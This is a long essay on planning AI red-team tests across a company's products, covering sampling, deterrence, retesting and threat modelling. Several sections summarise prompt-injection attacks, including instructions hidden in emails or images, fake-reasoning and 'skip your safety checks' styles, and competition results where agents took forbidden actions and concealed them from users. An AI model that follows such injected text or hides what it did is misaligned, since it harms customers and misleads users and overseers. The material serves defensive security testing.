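The Gujarat results suggest that testers should have some freedom to depart from a score, because people who know the targets may have information that the score leaves out. The best reason to override a score is a specific fact it omits. If the coding assistant gained permission to publish code yesterday and the score dates from last month, the red team should move it up without waiting for the next update. It should also move up a product with no score, since a missing score does not mean the risk is low. A newly published attack or a tip from an employee could also justify an override.

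A tester's hunch is harder to assess. An experienced tester may notice that a product behaves oddly before she can explain why, so the company should let testers act on some hunches. It could reserve up to ten of its 40 tests for overrides, including those based on hunches, and make the testers choose which overrides matter most. A product manager's complaint that a test would be inconvenient is not evidence about risk. The company should treat it as a safety or scheduling matter, and log it as such if it changes the choice of test.

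Testers also have to know what the score includes. If it already includes the new permission, moving the product up again counts that permission twice. The contents of a score are easier to check in a simple formula than in a machine-learning model, which is one reason for a small company to prefer the formula. In The Regulatory Review, the OSHA researchers themselves acknowledge concerns about the transparency and fairness of "black box" predictions.

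### Checking the overrides afterwards

An override replaces one target with another, so the log entry has to cover both. It should include the score version and the evidence for the change. It should also define what counts as a failure, because a tester who wants to justify her choice could otherwise count a trivial one. After the test, someone adds the result, its severity and the hours spent.

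Even with such a log, if the red team tests the coding assistant instead of the invoice product and finds a flaw, nobody knows whether it would have found a worse one in the invoice product. The company can compare the testers' choices with the score's rankings by tossing a coin for each override that is not urgent. It tests the target the testers want on heads and the target the score ranked higher on tails. The two groups of decisions are then comparable, which they would not be if testers got their way only when they felt strongly.

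The people who run and judge the test should not know how the coin landed. Similarly, in the Gujarat study, the officials who decided whether to penalise a plant did not know whether it was in the group with extra inspections. This may be hard for a red team to arrange if the same three people choose the targets and attack them. In that case, someone else should at least judge how serious the failures are.

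With ten coin tosses a year, the company would have about 20 tests picked by the testers and 20 picked using the score after four years. Suppose eight of the testers' tests (40 per cent) and four of the score's (20 per cent) found serious failures. The 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from about 8 points in the score's favour to 44 in the testers' favour, so even a gap this large would not establish which method was better.

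The company can learn faster by comparing forecasts on all 40 tests, including those nobody disputed. Before each test, it records the probability of failure implied by the risk score, and the testers write down their own estimate. If the score implies 70 per cent, the testers say 40 per cent and the product fails, the squared errors are (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36, so the score was more accurate on that test. The company can then compare the average errors over a year to see which forecasts were closer. But the comparison covers only the targets chosen for testing, so both sets of forecasts could be good there and still be badly wrong about the rest of the list.

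## Dividing the tests between high-risk, random and repeat targets

The hypothetical company divides its 40 tests into three groups. Twenty go to the 20 products with the riskiest targets, one test each, and 12 go to products drawn at random from the other 180. The company uses the other eight to repeat attacks that succeeded before, which is enough to revisit every failure from the previous year if about a fifth of that year's 40 tests found one. If it used all 40 tests on the targets that its risk score and its testers rank highest, it would learn nothing about the products they rank low, and little about whether last year's repairs worked.

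The exact numbers are a judgement, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator that inspects public companies' auditors, splits its work in a similar way. According to its *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), the PCAOB reviewed 64 of that firm's audits in 2025. It chose 48 by risk and 12 at random, and gave four to a team that looks at emerging problems. The random choices are meant "to provide an element of unpredictability". The firm has no say in any of the choices, according to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*.

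The results give a rough idea of how many more failures a company would find if it chose all its tests by risk instead of choosing some at random. From 2023 to 2025, the PCAOB chose 139 of the firm's audits by risk and found that in 39 of them (28 per cent) the auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion. It found the same problem in only four of the other 48 audits (8 per cent). If the company's tests found serious failures at those rates, its 12 random tests would find about 2.4 fewer a year than 12 more tests chosen by risk.

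One thing the company gets in return is a steadier measure of change. The number of Ernst & Young audits with serious deficiencies fell from 18 in 2024 to three in 2025, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calls the improvement at the largest firms "remarkable". The firm's audits may have improved, but the PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable over time, because it inspects a different mix of audits each year. A random sample drawn the same way every year avoids that problem if it is big enough, but 12 audits are too few. At most one of the 12 randomly selected audits in 2024 had a serious deficiency, so finding none in 2025 is very weak evidence of improvement.

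### Drawing 12 products from 180

In a simple lottery, each of the 180 products would have a 12 in 180, or 6.7 per cent, chance of being tested each year. But some of these products narrowly missed the top 20, while others only give customers the opening hours. Stratified selection lets the red team give the more dangerous products a higher chance of being tested without leaving any out.

The red team first sorts the 180 products into groups, called strata. Suppose 30 can move money or read private records, 60 can read other internal data, and 90 can do none of these. The team then decides how many of the 12 tests each stratum gets and holds a separate lottery within each one, where every product has the same chance of being picked.

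| Stratum | Products | Tests | Chance of a test | Products each test stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 6 | 20% | 5 |
| Middle | 60 | 4 | 6.7% | 15 |
| Low | 90 | 2 | 2.2% | 45 |

The last column corrects for the unequal chances of selection. Suppose two of the six high-stratum products fail, along with one of the four in the middle stratum and neither of the two in the low one. Six of the 20 products chosen by risk also fail, and each of these counts once because the red team was certain to test it. The estimate for the whole company is 6 + (2 × 5) + (1 × 15) = 31 failing products out of 200, or 15.5 per cent. The uncorrected rate would be 9 out of 32, or 28 per cent. The drawback of the correction is that a single failure in the low stratum would have added 45 products to the estimate.

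This arithmetic fails if a product has no chance of being tested, because no tested product can represent it. Its team also has no reason to fear the red team, and the score that marked the product as harmless may be wrong. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, guards against both problems. Under its *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), inspectors visit workplaces with high or rising injury rates, but also a random sample of those that reported low rates, to check that the reports are reliable. They also visit a random sample of employers that sent in no figures, so that nobody can avoid inspection by not reporting. The company could similarly put any product whose team ignores the annual questionnaire into the high stratum.

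OSHA also makes it hard for local offices to drop workplaces they would rather not visit. Software draws a batch of five to 50 workplaces, which the office can visit in any order. With few exceptions, the office has to open an inspection at every one before it starts another batch, and it must record the reason for any deletion. A red team needs a similar rule, because swapping targets without recording it would make the chances in the table wrong.

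### A method from tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps its random and risk-based choices apart. It audits about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and separately audits suspicious returns to collect the money. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to find out whether one set of audits could do both jobs. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, has five steps:

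1. A statistical model trained on earlier audits predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would bring in.
2. Auditors take a set number of returns with the highest predictions.
3. They sort the remaining returns into strata with similar predictions.
4. For each audit left in the budget, they draw a stratum at random, with better odds for strata with higher predictions, and then draw one return from it with equal chances.
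5. To estimate the unpaid tax on all returns, they divide each result by that return's chance of selection.

The fifth step, Horvitz-Thompson estimation, applies the same correction as the last column of the company's table. A return with a one in five chance of selection counts as five returns. The auditors can also adjust how strongly the draw favours high predictions. Giving all returns nearly equal chances makes the estimate more stable but brings in less money. They can also set a minimum chance of selection for every stratum, so that no single result gets a very large weight.

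Henderson and colleagues tried the method on random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results the IRS already knew. For each year, they used the method to choose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and gave it the results after a delay. They repeated this 20 times on different subsets of the data and compared several ways of choosing returns. In the table, bias is the average difference between the estimates and the truth across the runs, and spread is how much the estimates varied from run to run (their standard deviation).

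| Way of choosing | Extra tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random picks | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
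| Random only | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random selection, and only 5 to 7 per cent less than selecting only the highest predictions. Its estimates were almost exactly right on average, but an agency gets only one run, in which the estimate could easily be a quarter too high or too low. The typical error, combining bias and spread (the square root of the sum of their squares), is about 25 per cent for the steadier setting of Adaptive Bin Sampling, 19 per cent for highest predictions only, and 10 per cent for highest predictions plus some random picks.

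The biased methods usually came closer by estimating unpaid tax with the model itself, which drew on hundreds of audits a year and 500 facts about each return. But Henderson and colleagues consider such estimates unacceptable for many public agencies, because nothing guarantees that the model is right. The company also has too few test results to build such a model. To weight results by the chance of selection, the red team only needs to know what those chances were.

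The company should change one detail of Adaptive Bin Sampling by fixing the number of tests per stratum at six, four and two. The paper's method randomly draws a stratum for each audit, which works well with hundreds of audits. With only 12 tests and a one in six chance of drawing the low stratum each time, the red team would miss that stratum completely in about one year in nine.

The experiment also did not measure how taxpayers would respond to the method, since taxpayers in 2006 could not react to something invented later. Henderson and colleagues list the effect of audit policy on evasion among the questions that remain.

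### How likely a test must be to deter neglect

Game theorists study that response with inspection games, which model an inspector with too few resources to check everything and someone with a reason to break the rules. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to arms-control problems in the 1960s, but *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives a simpler example from public transport in Munich. If inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would buy a ticket and the checks would bring in no fines. If they checked nobody, a passenger who cared only about money would never buy a ticket. Neither policy is stable, so inspectors should check at random, just often enough that dodging the fare saves no money on average. That happens when the chance of a check multiplied by the fine equals the fare. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, for instance,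 inspectors need to check 5 per cent of passengers.

For a product team, the equivalent of dodging the fare is neglect, such as leaving alerts unread or filters out of date. Neglect saves work, but a test may expose it. Unlike a ticket check, the test can also miss what it is looking for, so its sensitivity matters. Neglect does not pay if

chance of a test × test sensitivity × penalty > gain from neglect

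Suppose neglecting its product saves a team one week of work a year, and a team caught doing so has to delay its next release by ten weeks. If a test detects neglect 60 per cent of the time, the expected penalty in weeks is six times the chance of a test (0.6 × 10). This exceeds the one week gained only if the chance of a test is more than about 17 per cent. In a variant that Avenhaus applies to arms-control treaties, a violator who is caught also loses the gain, which would lower the threshold to about 15 per cent. But a team that has ignored its alerts for six months has already had the free time, so 17 per cent fits better.

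A simple lottery among the 180 products, with its 6.7 per cent chance, would therefore deter nobody. Stratification would deter neglect in the high stratum, where each of the 30 products has a 20 per cent chance of being tested, but the other 150 would remain well below the threshold. At the same level of sensitivity, the penalty would have to exceed 25 weeks to deter neglect in the middle stratum and 75 weeks in the low stratum. No manager would impose a 75-week penalty over a chatbot that gives opening hours. Spreading the tests differently would not help much, since 12 tests can keep fewer than 72 products above 17 per cent. For the rest, the company needs cheaper checks, such as a monthly log search for alerts that nobody has opened.

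Concentrating tests on the high-risk stratum also agrees with the theory. Avenhaus reports that inspectors should put more effort into strata where breaking the rules is more profitable, and that most violations will still occur there despite the extra effort.

None of this works unless teams know their odds of being tested. Avenhaus and colleagues use the term "leader" for an inspector who announces a strategy and commits to it. The company can do the same by publishing the chance of a test in the high-risk stratum and the penalty for neglect, while keeping secret which targets it has drawn.

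Tested products also have to stay in the draw, so that their teams remain careful. OSHA normally waits 36 months after a comprehensive inspection before inspecting a workplace again, unless the employer is on its list of severe violators. AI products change too fast for a gap that long. von Stengel (2014) generalises a classic game in which an inspector has to spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. The company can simply shuffle 12 slips, six marked "high", four "middle" and two "low", and open one each month. The red team then draws a product from that stratum, including any it has already tested. Because the same product can come up twice, the yearly chance of a test in the high stratum falls from 20 to about 18 per cent, which is still just enough.

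### Why deterrence is weaker for AI teams

The calculation assumes that teams choose to neglect their products, but many AI failures are unintentional. A team may not know that its assistant obeys instructions hidden in a calendar invitation. It gained nothing by leaving the flaw there, so the threat of a penalty gives it no new reason to act. Avenhaus notes that some passengers also break the rules by accident, for example by leaving a monthly pass at home, and that including them in the model makes little difference. Including accidental failures could make a large difference for AI products, where even a careful team may often fail.

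Suppose a careful team fails 20 per cent of tests and a neglectful one fails 60 per cent, and both receive the same penalty. Being careful reduces the chance of failing a test by only 40 percentage points, so the chance of a test has to exceed 1 ÷ (0.4 × 10), or 25 per cent, to deter neglect. None of the 180 products is that likely to be tested. Penalising careful teams also gives them a reason to hide problems from the red team. The company should therefore penalise teams only when there is evidence of neglect, such as a week of unread alerts, and treat other failures as problems to fix.

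Munich also shows that a correct inspection rate may not be enough. Avenhaus says the city's figures roughly satisfied the formula, so in theory the fines should have covered the cost of the inspectors. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half. One likely reason is that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away. AI teams that can recognise a test from its account or wording have the same advantage, so their real chance of being caught is lower than the announced one.

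The numbers are also uncertain. Managers can only guess how much work neglect saves, and they may be unwilling to delay a release when the time comes. The engineer who skips the alerts may not be the person who suffers from the delay. The 17 per cent rule is more useful for showing that a tiny chance of a test needs an implausibly large penalty to deter neglect than for choosing between, say, 15 and 20 per cent.

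### When to repeat a test

A repeat test is worthwhile when something has changed that could affect the earlier result, most obviously a repair. GAO reports that TSA's Inspection office sometimes runs another covert test after the agency has closed a vulnerability. PCAOB may check a sample of the repairs that audit firms make. After a repair, the red team should try both the original attack and a new version of it. If only the new version works, the developers have probably blocked the old wording without fixing the flaw. The red team should also wait a random number of weeks before retesting, because developers who have just reported a repair will expect a check.

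A new model is another reason to repeat a test, because it may bring back a fault that the team had fixed by changing the old model's instructions. A supplier can update the model behind dozens of products on the same day, far more than eight repeat tests can cover. The company could run automated prompts on all of them and keep the unannounced repeats for products whose earlier failures could have done the most harm.

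New connectors and permissions can make an old failure worse. A search tool that shows confidential files to staff is a contained problem until someone connects it to outgoing email. Managers may have reasonably left such a flaw alone at first, so the red team should retest accepted flaws as well as repaired ones.

Which changes matter depends on why the product failed. If the incident responders missed an alarm, a new model is largely irrelevant, but a new shift rota or alert system is a good reason to repeat the test. Choosing repeat tests this way works only if testers record causes accurately, which TSA's testers struggled to do. They had to attribute each screener's failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or a failure to take the procedure seriously. GAO watched headquarters testers choose the same cause for most failures, and they said they picked it by default after ruling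 out the other two. GAO reports that TSA later gave testers a preset list of causes tied to the procedure under test. A red team could also choose from specific causes, such as "filter missed the attack" or "nobody opened the alert".

Some repeat tests don't need to be secret. If the fault was in a filter, testers can check the repair on a staging copy with the team's help, which leaves the eight unannounced repeats for failures that involved people. If more than eight candidates remain, the red team can take the six most harmful and draw two at random from the rest, so that no team can assume its repair will go unchecked. Results from repeats should stay out of the company's estimated failure rate, because the red team chose those targets for their past failures.

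### Finding more than the company can repair

A red team can retest a repair only if someone has made it. In 2015, TSA set up a process to ensure that its offices dealt with systemic weaknesses. The Inspection office submitted nine weaknesses, three of them directly about screening passengers or checked bags. GAO found that the process had not formally resolved any of them by September 2018. TSA had closed one after two years because the office concerned had changed its policy in response to Inspection's interim findings. The other eight had been open for four months to two and a half years. Three of these had waited four, five and seven months for TSA to decide which office was responsible.

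According to GAO, the same eight cases were still open in June 2019, the oldest after 39 months. TSA officials said that some solutions needed new technology or the agreement of several offices, and that changes of leadership and staff had caused delays. They also said that Inspection helped other offices put interim measures in place while cases were open. But GAO found that part of the problem was that nobody had set deadlines for the main steps or a way to monitor progress.

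TSA's revised rules, as GAO describes them, allow 60 days to name an office to lead the work of fixing a weakness and to draw up a plan. Each weakness gets a senior sponsor and a quarterly review, and cases that miss their milestones go to a group that includes the head of the agency. GAO's follow-up records these changes but not whether they led to faster repairs.

The hypothetical company could also build up a backlog. Suppose its 40 tests find 11 failures a year and its engineers can repair seven. After three years, 12 failures are waiting, and most new discoveries only add to the backlog. A new discovery can still be valuable if it is worse than everything in the backlog, or if a manager can limit the damage the same day by removing a permission. But if the backlog exceeds a year's repair work, the company should cut some of the 20 risk-based tests and put the money into repairs. It should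 keep the 12 random tests, because they measure how common failures are whether or not the engineers have fixed the earlier ones.

The company can also avoid TSA's wait for someone to take responsibility. The team that runs a product is responsible for most of its failures, but a flaw in a filter that 90 products share could leave 90 teams waiting for one another to act. The company should decide who is responsible for each shared part before the red team attacks it.

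## Choosing integrations and failure modes within a product

A risk score or a lottery can pick a product, but the red team still has to decide what to attack inside it. Suppose the product is a support assistant that reads and replies to customers' emails, searches customer records and issues refunds. If it has five integrations with eight failure modes each, the red team has 40 possible targets and one unannounced test.

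A threat model helps the team narrow the 40. CSET defines a threat model as a description of the system, its relevant vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might arise, including the people involved. The threat model limits what testers may try and defines what counts as a harmful result, so the team should write it before anyone attacks the system.

### From harms to a few paths

Following Microsoft's advice to start with possible harms, the red team lists three serious ones. The assistant could reveal one customer's details to someone else, pay a refund that isn't owed, or close a complaint without answering it. The most likely attackers are people who already cheat refund desks, but a stalker might want a customer's address. The team then asks four questions about the product.

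**Who can supply input?** Anyone can email the assistant, with or without an attachment. Customers can also type delivery instructions into their own records, which the assistant reads when it looks up an order. Employees can add notes to any record. Combining these four inputs (email text, attachments, delivery instructions and employee notes) with three harms gives 12 paths. The team sets aside the three paths that use employee notes for now because they require an employee's login, which leaves nine.

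**What can the assistant reach?** The assistant needs only the record of the customer who wrote to it. But if its search tool can open every customer's record because nobody restricted it, a leak could expose any customer's data.

The system can refund up to $100 without approval. One false refund would hardly matter, but 500 refunds of $100 would cost $50,000. Closing someone else's complaint earns an attacker nothing and usually harms only one customer, so the team drops those paths too, which leaves six.

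A refund fraud could run for up to a week before anyone noticed, because the finance department compares refunds with returned goods every Friday. Nobody routinely reads the assistant's replies. A filter checks emails and the text of attachments for hidden instructions, but not pictures or the delivery instructions from the company's own database.

The filter's gaps point to two of the six paths. The team adds a third path that involves no attacker at all.

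| Path | Who could start it | Harm | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery instructions make the assistant reveal another customer's address | Anyone with an account | A stalker finds a victim | Probably nobody |
| A picture of a receipt makes it pay an undue refund | Anyone with an account | Up to $100 per email | Finance, within a week |
| It confuses two customers who have the same name | An honest customer | Private details reach a stranger | The customer who receives them |

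The last kind of path is easy to leave out. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that most AI safety research assumes a deliberate attacker. They think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when someone has worked to get it.

The unannounced test is best used on the refund path, although the address leak is the most dangerous of the three. The refund path depends on whether finance staff spot a false refund on a normal Friday, which only an unannounced test can show. If nobody reads the replies, testing the address leak doesn't require surprise, and testers can try the attack with fictional customers on a staging copy. They can check for confused names the same way. If the security team claims that an alarm would catch the address leak, that claim would also deserve an unannounced test.

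### What Microsoft's testers found

The paths above are based on guesses about where the assistant is weak. Evidence from other AI products can improve those guesses, but most of it comes from simulations or developers' accounts of their own work.

Microsoft's red team found that attacks on whole systems often work best. In one operation, testers used prompts in a language with little training data to discover a product's internal functions. They then planted an instruction that made the model write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. A test of the model alone would have missed this last step.

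The list of failure modes should include ordinary software flaws, since sometimes the model is not at fault. Another Microsoft product processed videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, and an attacker could have gained access to internal resources by uploading a specially made file. The support assistant may have a similar weakness in the software that opens its attachments.

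Simple attacks also worked well. One model that could read images usually refused when testers typed a request for illegal content, but often complied when they laid the instructions over a picture. This makes an attack through the picture of a receipt more plausible, especially because the company's filter doesn't check pictures.

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output, and that it can reveal any private information in that input. A red team that accepts this can spend less time proving that the model can be manipulated and more time testing whether permissions, filters and staff would limit the damage.

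These lessons come from one company's work up to October 2024. The company chose its examples to illustrate the lessons, so the examples don't provide failure rates.

### Failure rates in two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking AI agents, meaning models that can operate tools, in 44 simulated workplaces such as a medical office. The agents ran on 22 models. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 made an agent break its rules. Every model failed repeatedly in every type of task.

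The results differed greatly between direct attacks, in which the attacker talks to the agent, and indirect attacks, in which the attacker hides instructions in data the agent reads. The table shows the percentage of user sessions in which an attack succeeded.

| What the agent did | Direct attack | Indirect attack |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed private information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Took a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
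| Produced forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| All attacks | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The direct total also includes attempts to give the agent harmful goals, which succeeded in 7 per cent of sessions and had no indirect version.

A customer who emails the support assistant to ask for an undue refund is close to making a direct attack. An attack placed in the delivery instructions is indirect, because the assistant finds it while searching its records. The competition's results therefore support the team's decision to look beyond the wording of emails. But participants chose what to attack, and the direct and indirect tasks were not matched for difficulty, so the attack route may not explain all of the difference in results.

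A later competition covered only indirect attacks and also required attackers to hide what they had done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. In one scenario, a marketing email contains instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The attack succeeds only if the assistant follows the instructions and its reply to the user shows no sign of having done so.

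Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3 per cent of the total. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not directly comparable with the 27 per cent in the earlier competition, which counted sessions that could include several attempts and did not require concealment. The models and scenarios also differed.

The more robust the model, the more the choice of scenario matters. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, so a tester could eventually have found a failure in any of them. They broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13, despite about 12,000 attempts, so a tester who picked one of the other 24 might have concluded that the model was safe.

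The weakest integration also varied by model. Agents that called software tools failed most often overall, in 4.8 per cent of attempts, against 3.1 per cent for agents that operated a screen and 2.5 per cent for those that wrote code. But Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 16.2 per cent of attempts when it operated a screen, nearly twice its rate with software tools. A red team should therefore find out which model a product runs on before deciding which integration looks weakest.

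Because of the concealment rule, the competition's results understate the risk for the support assistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but its reply hid the action in only about half of those cases. In the competition, a reply that revealed the attack could have warned an innocent user. The support assistant replies to the person who wrote to it, and in a refund fraud that person is the attacker. An honest reply would warn nobody else, so the 16 per cent figure is more relevant.

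In other ways the competition was easier than a real attack. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. A fraudster who can exchange several emails with the support assistant might do better. The models also date from 2025, and most ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off.

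Some of the study's authors work for developers whose models were tested, several in all, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, so they are unlikely to have favoured one developer.

The most successful styles of attack were simple. Attackers inserted text that imitated the model's own reasoning, told it to skip its safety checks, or promised rewards and threatened punishments. Each style worked in about 4 per cent of attempts. This fits Microsoft's experience, although the attackers were typing into a web page and had little opportunity to try anything more technical.

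### Structured threat models and open-ended exploration

A threat model focuses the test on a few paths, but the assistant may fail in a way nobody thought of. People who work on red-teaming disagree about how closely testers should follow a plan.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a position paper written mainly by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends that AI red teams adopt the threat modelling that cybersecurity teams use. Attackers do not care whether a weakness lies in the AI or in the software around it, so the paper argues that testers should imitate the goals, resources and methods of particular attackers. It recommends basing profiles of these attackers on threat intelligence and the system's own logs, and updating them often. It also advises testers to make the threat model as specific as possible and follow it closely.

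The paper criticises AI testers for ignoring easier ways to do the same harm. Some researchers, for example, work hard to make a chatbot reveal information that anyone could find with a web search. Similarly, if a fraudster can get the same refund by phoning the company and telling a sad story, fixing the support assistant will save little money until the company also trains its phone staff.

The paper cites a review of 99 publications on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams to support its argument. No AI publication reported a planning stage before the attack or an analysis of vulnerabilities, and no cybersecurity publication reported an attack on an AI component. This suggests that the two groups could learn from each other, but it is weak evidence of what teams do, because a team may plan carefully without writing about it.

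The paper briefly describes the opposing view that AI is too different from other software, and that cybersecurity habits could impose the wrong structure on it while the field is changing fast. The paper partly agrees. It says that AI models routinely fail in ways people do not predict, and it recommends developing tests for rare failures. A profile of known attackers will not include failures that nobody has seen.

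Some failures also involve no attacker. Microsoft's testers held long conversations with chatbots while posing as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked about self-harm. They were still working with psychologists and doctors on guidelines for judging the replies. A tester working from a threat model built around refund fraud would not think to check how the support assistant responds to a customer who mentions suicide while returning a late husband's shoes.

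The later of the two competitions supports giving testers freedom over methods. The organisers fixed the harmful action in each scenario but let participants write whatever they liked. One participant's template, which told the model that it was in a simulation with a control panel, worked with minor changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A planner might not have listed this template, though the participant may have adapted a known trick. Because the goals were fixed, the competition provides little evidence about whether testers should also choose the goals.

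Automated tools can unintentionally narrow a red team's search. CSET examined 23 resources for AI red-teaming, 18 of which could run tests themselves. More than half of those 18 used an AI model to judge the results, and none explicitly supported human scoring. An automated judge set up to look for leaked addresses may miss a strange reply that a person would have followed up, so someone should read at least a sample of the conversations.

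Neither side offers an experiment comparing what similar teams find in the same product with and without a detailed threat model. The red team has only one unannounced test for the assistant, so it has good reason to choose the harm in advance, because the control group needs to prepare for a refund rather than an unknown event. The red team can let the testers choose the method. It can also reserve a day for them to explore the staging copy without a goal, and add anything they find to the test list.

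### How financial firms choose scenarios

Financial regulators in the European Union have written a compromise of this kind into their rules. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on the resilience of financial firms' computer systems, requires selected firms to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2025). These are the covert tests on live systems that the TIBER-EU framework describes.

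The firm first chooses which of its critical or important functions to include in the test. The European Central Bank (ECB) counts a function as critical or important if disrupting it would materially damage the firm's finances, its services or its ability to comply with the law. Under the European Commission's rules, firms should consider, among other things, how much the financial sector depends on the function, whether a substitute exists and any threat intelligence about it.

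The ECB suggests a maximum of ten functions as a rule of thumb, and a firm that leaves others out must explain why. For each system that supports a chosen function, the control group sets at least one "flag", an objective for the attackers such as gaining access to confidential data. The attackers may reach a flag through any part of the firm's computer network. If the company treated paying refunds as a critical function, for example, a flag might be getting a $50 refund paid to a fictional customer.

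An outside threat intelligence provider then studies the firm for about four weeks. It looks for information that would help an attacker, such as leaked passwords, and for groups likely to attack. It uses its findings to propose scenarios that vary in attacker and method and together cover every function in the test. The head of the control group selects at least three after considering the provider's recommendation, the views of the authority's test managers, the testers' opinion of what is feasible, and the firm's size and risks.

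At most one scenario may depart from the intelligence. The ECB calls it "scenario-X" and lets it use methods that experts expect but nobody has seen yet. If the firm did not plan one, the testers can turn an existing scenario into scenario-X during the attack, provided the control group and the test manager agree. A test has at least three scenarios, so at most a third of them can be speculative.

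The ECB also wants the scenarios to cover different harms, including one that interrupts a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes confidential information. Under this rule, the red team testing the support assistant would have to consider a leaked address and, say, a flood of emails that stops the assistant from answering anyone, as well as refund fraud.

The method depends on good intelligence, and the ECB acknowledges that this intelligence has limits. Real attackers may prepare for months and can break the law to learn about a firm's internal systems, while an intelligence provider has a few weeks and must behave ethically. Neither the framework nor the regulation gives evidence that testers find more serious weaknesses by using intelligence than by relying on their own judgement.

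An AI company will usually know less about its attackers than a bank does. Its best source on likely attacks against the support assistant may be its records of refund fraud from before it had an assistant, because the same people have a reason to try again. Records of blocked emails can show what attackers have tried since. Neither source will reveal a new kind of attack, which is a reason to keep a place for scenario-X.

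### Covering combinations in pairs

Even after the red team has chosen its paths, it can carry them out in many ways. Suppose four details could affect whether an attack on the assistant works, and each has three options:

- **Way in:** the text of an email, an attachment or the delivery instructions
- **Style:** a plain request, a false claim of authority or fake reasoning
- **Language:** English, Spanish or Welsh
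- **Goal:** revealing a record, paying a refund or closing a complaint

Four details with three options each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Testers can reduce this to nine tests by using pairwise coverage, in which every option appears at least once with every option of each other detail.

| Test | Way in | Style | Language | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email text | Plain request | English | Reveal record |
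| 2 | Email text | False authority | Spanish | Pay refund |
| 3 | Email text | Fake reasoning | Welsh | Close complaint |
| 4 | Attachment | Plain request | Spanish | Close complaint |
| 5 | Attachment | False authority | Welsh | Reveal record |
| 6 | Attachment | Fake reasoning | English | Pay refund |
| 7 | Delivery instructions | Plain request | Welsh | Pay refund |
| 8 | Delivery instructions | False authority | English | Close complaint |
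| 9 | Delivery instructions | Fake reasoning | Spanish | Reveal record |

Four details form six pairs, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of options, so there are 54 combinations to cover. Each test covers six of them, so nine tests cover all 54 without repeating any. The team runs 9 tests instead of 81. If the assistant fails whenever someone writes in Welsh and asks for a refund, for instance, test 7 will trigger the failure.

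The nine tests can miss a failure that occurs only when three details are combined. Suppose the assistant pays an undue refund only when the request comes in an attachment and includes a false claim of authority. In Test 5, the request comes in an attachment with a false claim of authority, but it is for a record to be revealed. In Test 2, the request is for a refund and includes a false claim of authority, but it is in the text of an email. In Test 6, the request is for a refund and comes in an attachment, but it uses fake reasoning instead. The assistant would pass all three tests, and the flaw would go undetected.

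The details have 108 possible three-way combinations, and the nine tests cover only 36, so they have a two-in-three chance of missing a failure that depends on one particular three-way combination. Covering all 108 takes 27 tests, a third of the full 81. Microsoft's operation against private user data, which relied on three techniques in sequence, suggests that some serious failures need several conditions at once. The red team should add by hand any three-way combination identified as dangerous in its threat model, such as a false claim of authority in an attachment that asks for a refund.

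Pairwise coverage can also miss failures if the red team runs each test only once. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many did not work again. The red team should therefore run each of the nine tests several times. Three attempts at each would take 27 runs.

So many attempts against the live assistant would probably alert its team. The red team should run them on a staging copy and save the unannounced test for a refund attack that worked there.

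## What testing some products shows about the rest

From fiscal year 2006 to 2013, covert testers at the US border agency ran 144 operations at 86 of the 655 sites on their list. They told GAO that the results covered only the tested sites and could not show how well the agency detects nuclear material nationwide. They had not chosen the sites at random, so nobody could say how the 86 differed from the other 569.

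TSA's Inspection office once had the same problem. Its officials told GAO that before 2016 they could not apply their findings to other airports because of how they designed and ran the tests. The office then recruited a team with expertise in statistics and engineering. The team works out how many airports to test and makes sure they are chosen at random from the size categories the office wants to study.

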